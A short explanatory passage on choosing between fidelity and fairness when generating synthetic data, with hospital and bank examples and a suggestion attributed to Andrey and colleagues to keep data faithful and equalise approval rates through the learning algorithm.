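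The choice between the two aims depends on whether the data should show the real difference between the groups. A hospital that wants synthetic patients for teaching needs the women's symptoms to be as accurate as the men's, even though the symptoms reveal which patients are women. If a bank's records contain unjustified refusals, synthetic data that is faithful to both groups would reproduce them. Andrey and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants a model with equal approval rates should keep the synthetic data as close to the real data as possible and use a learning algorithm designed to equalise the rates.
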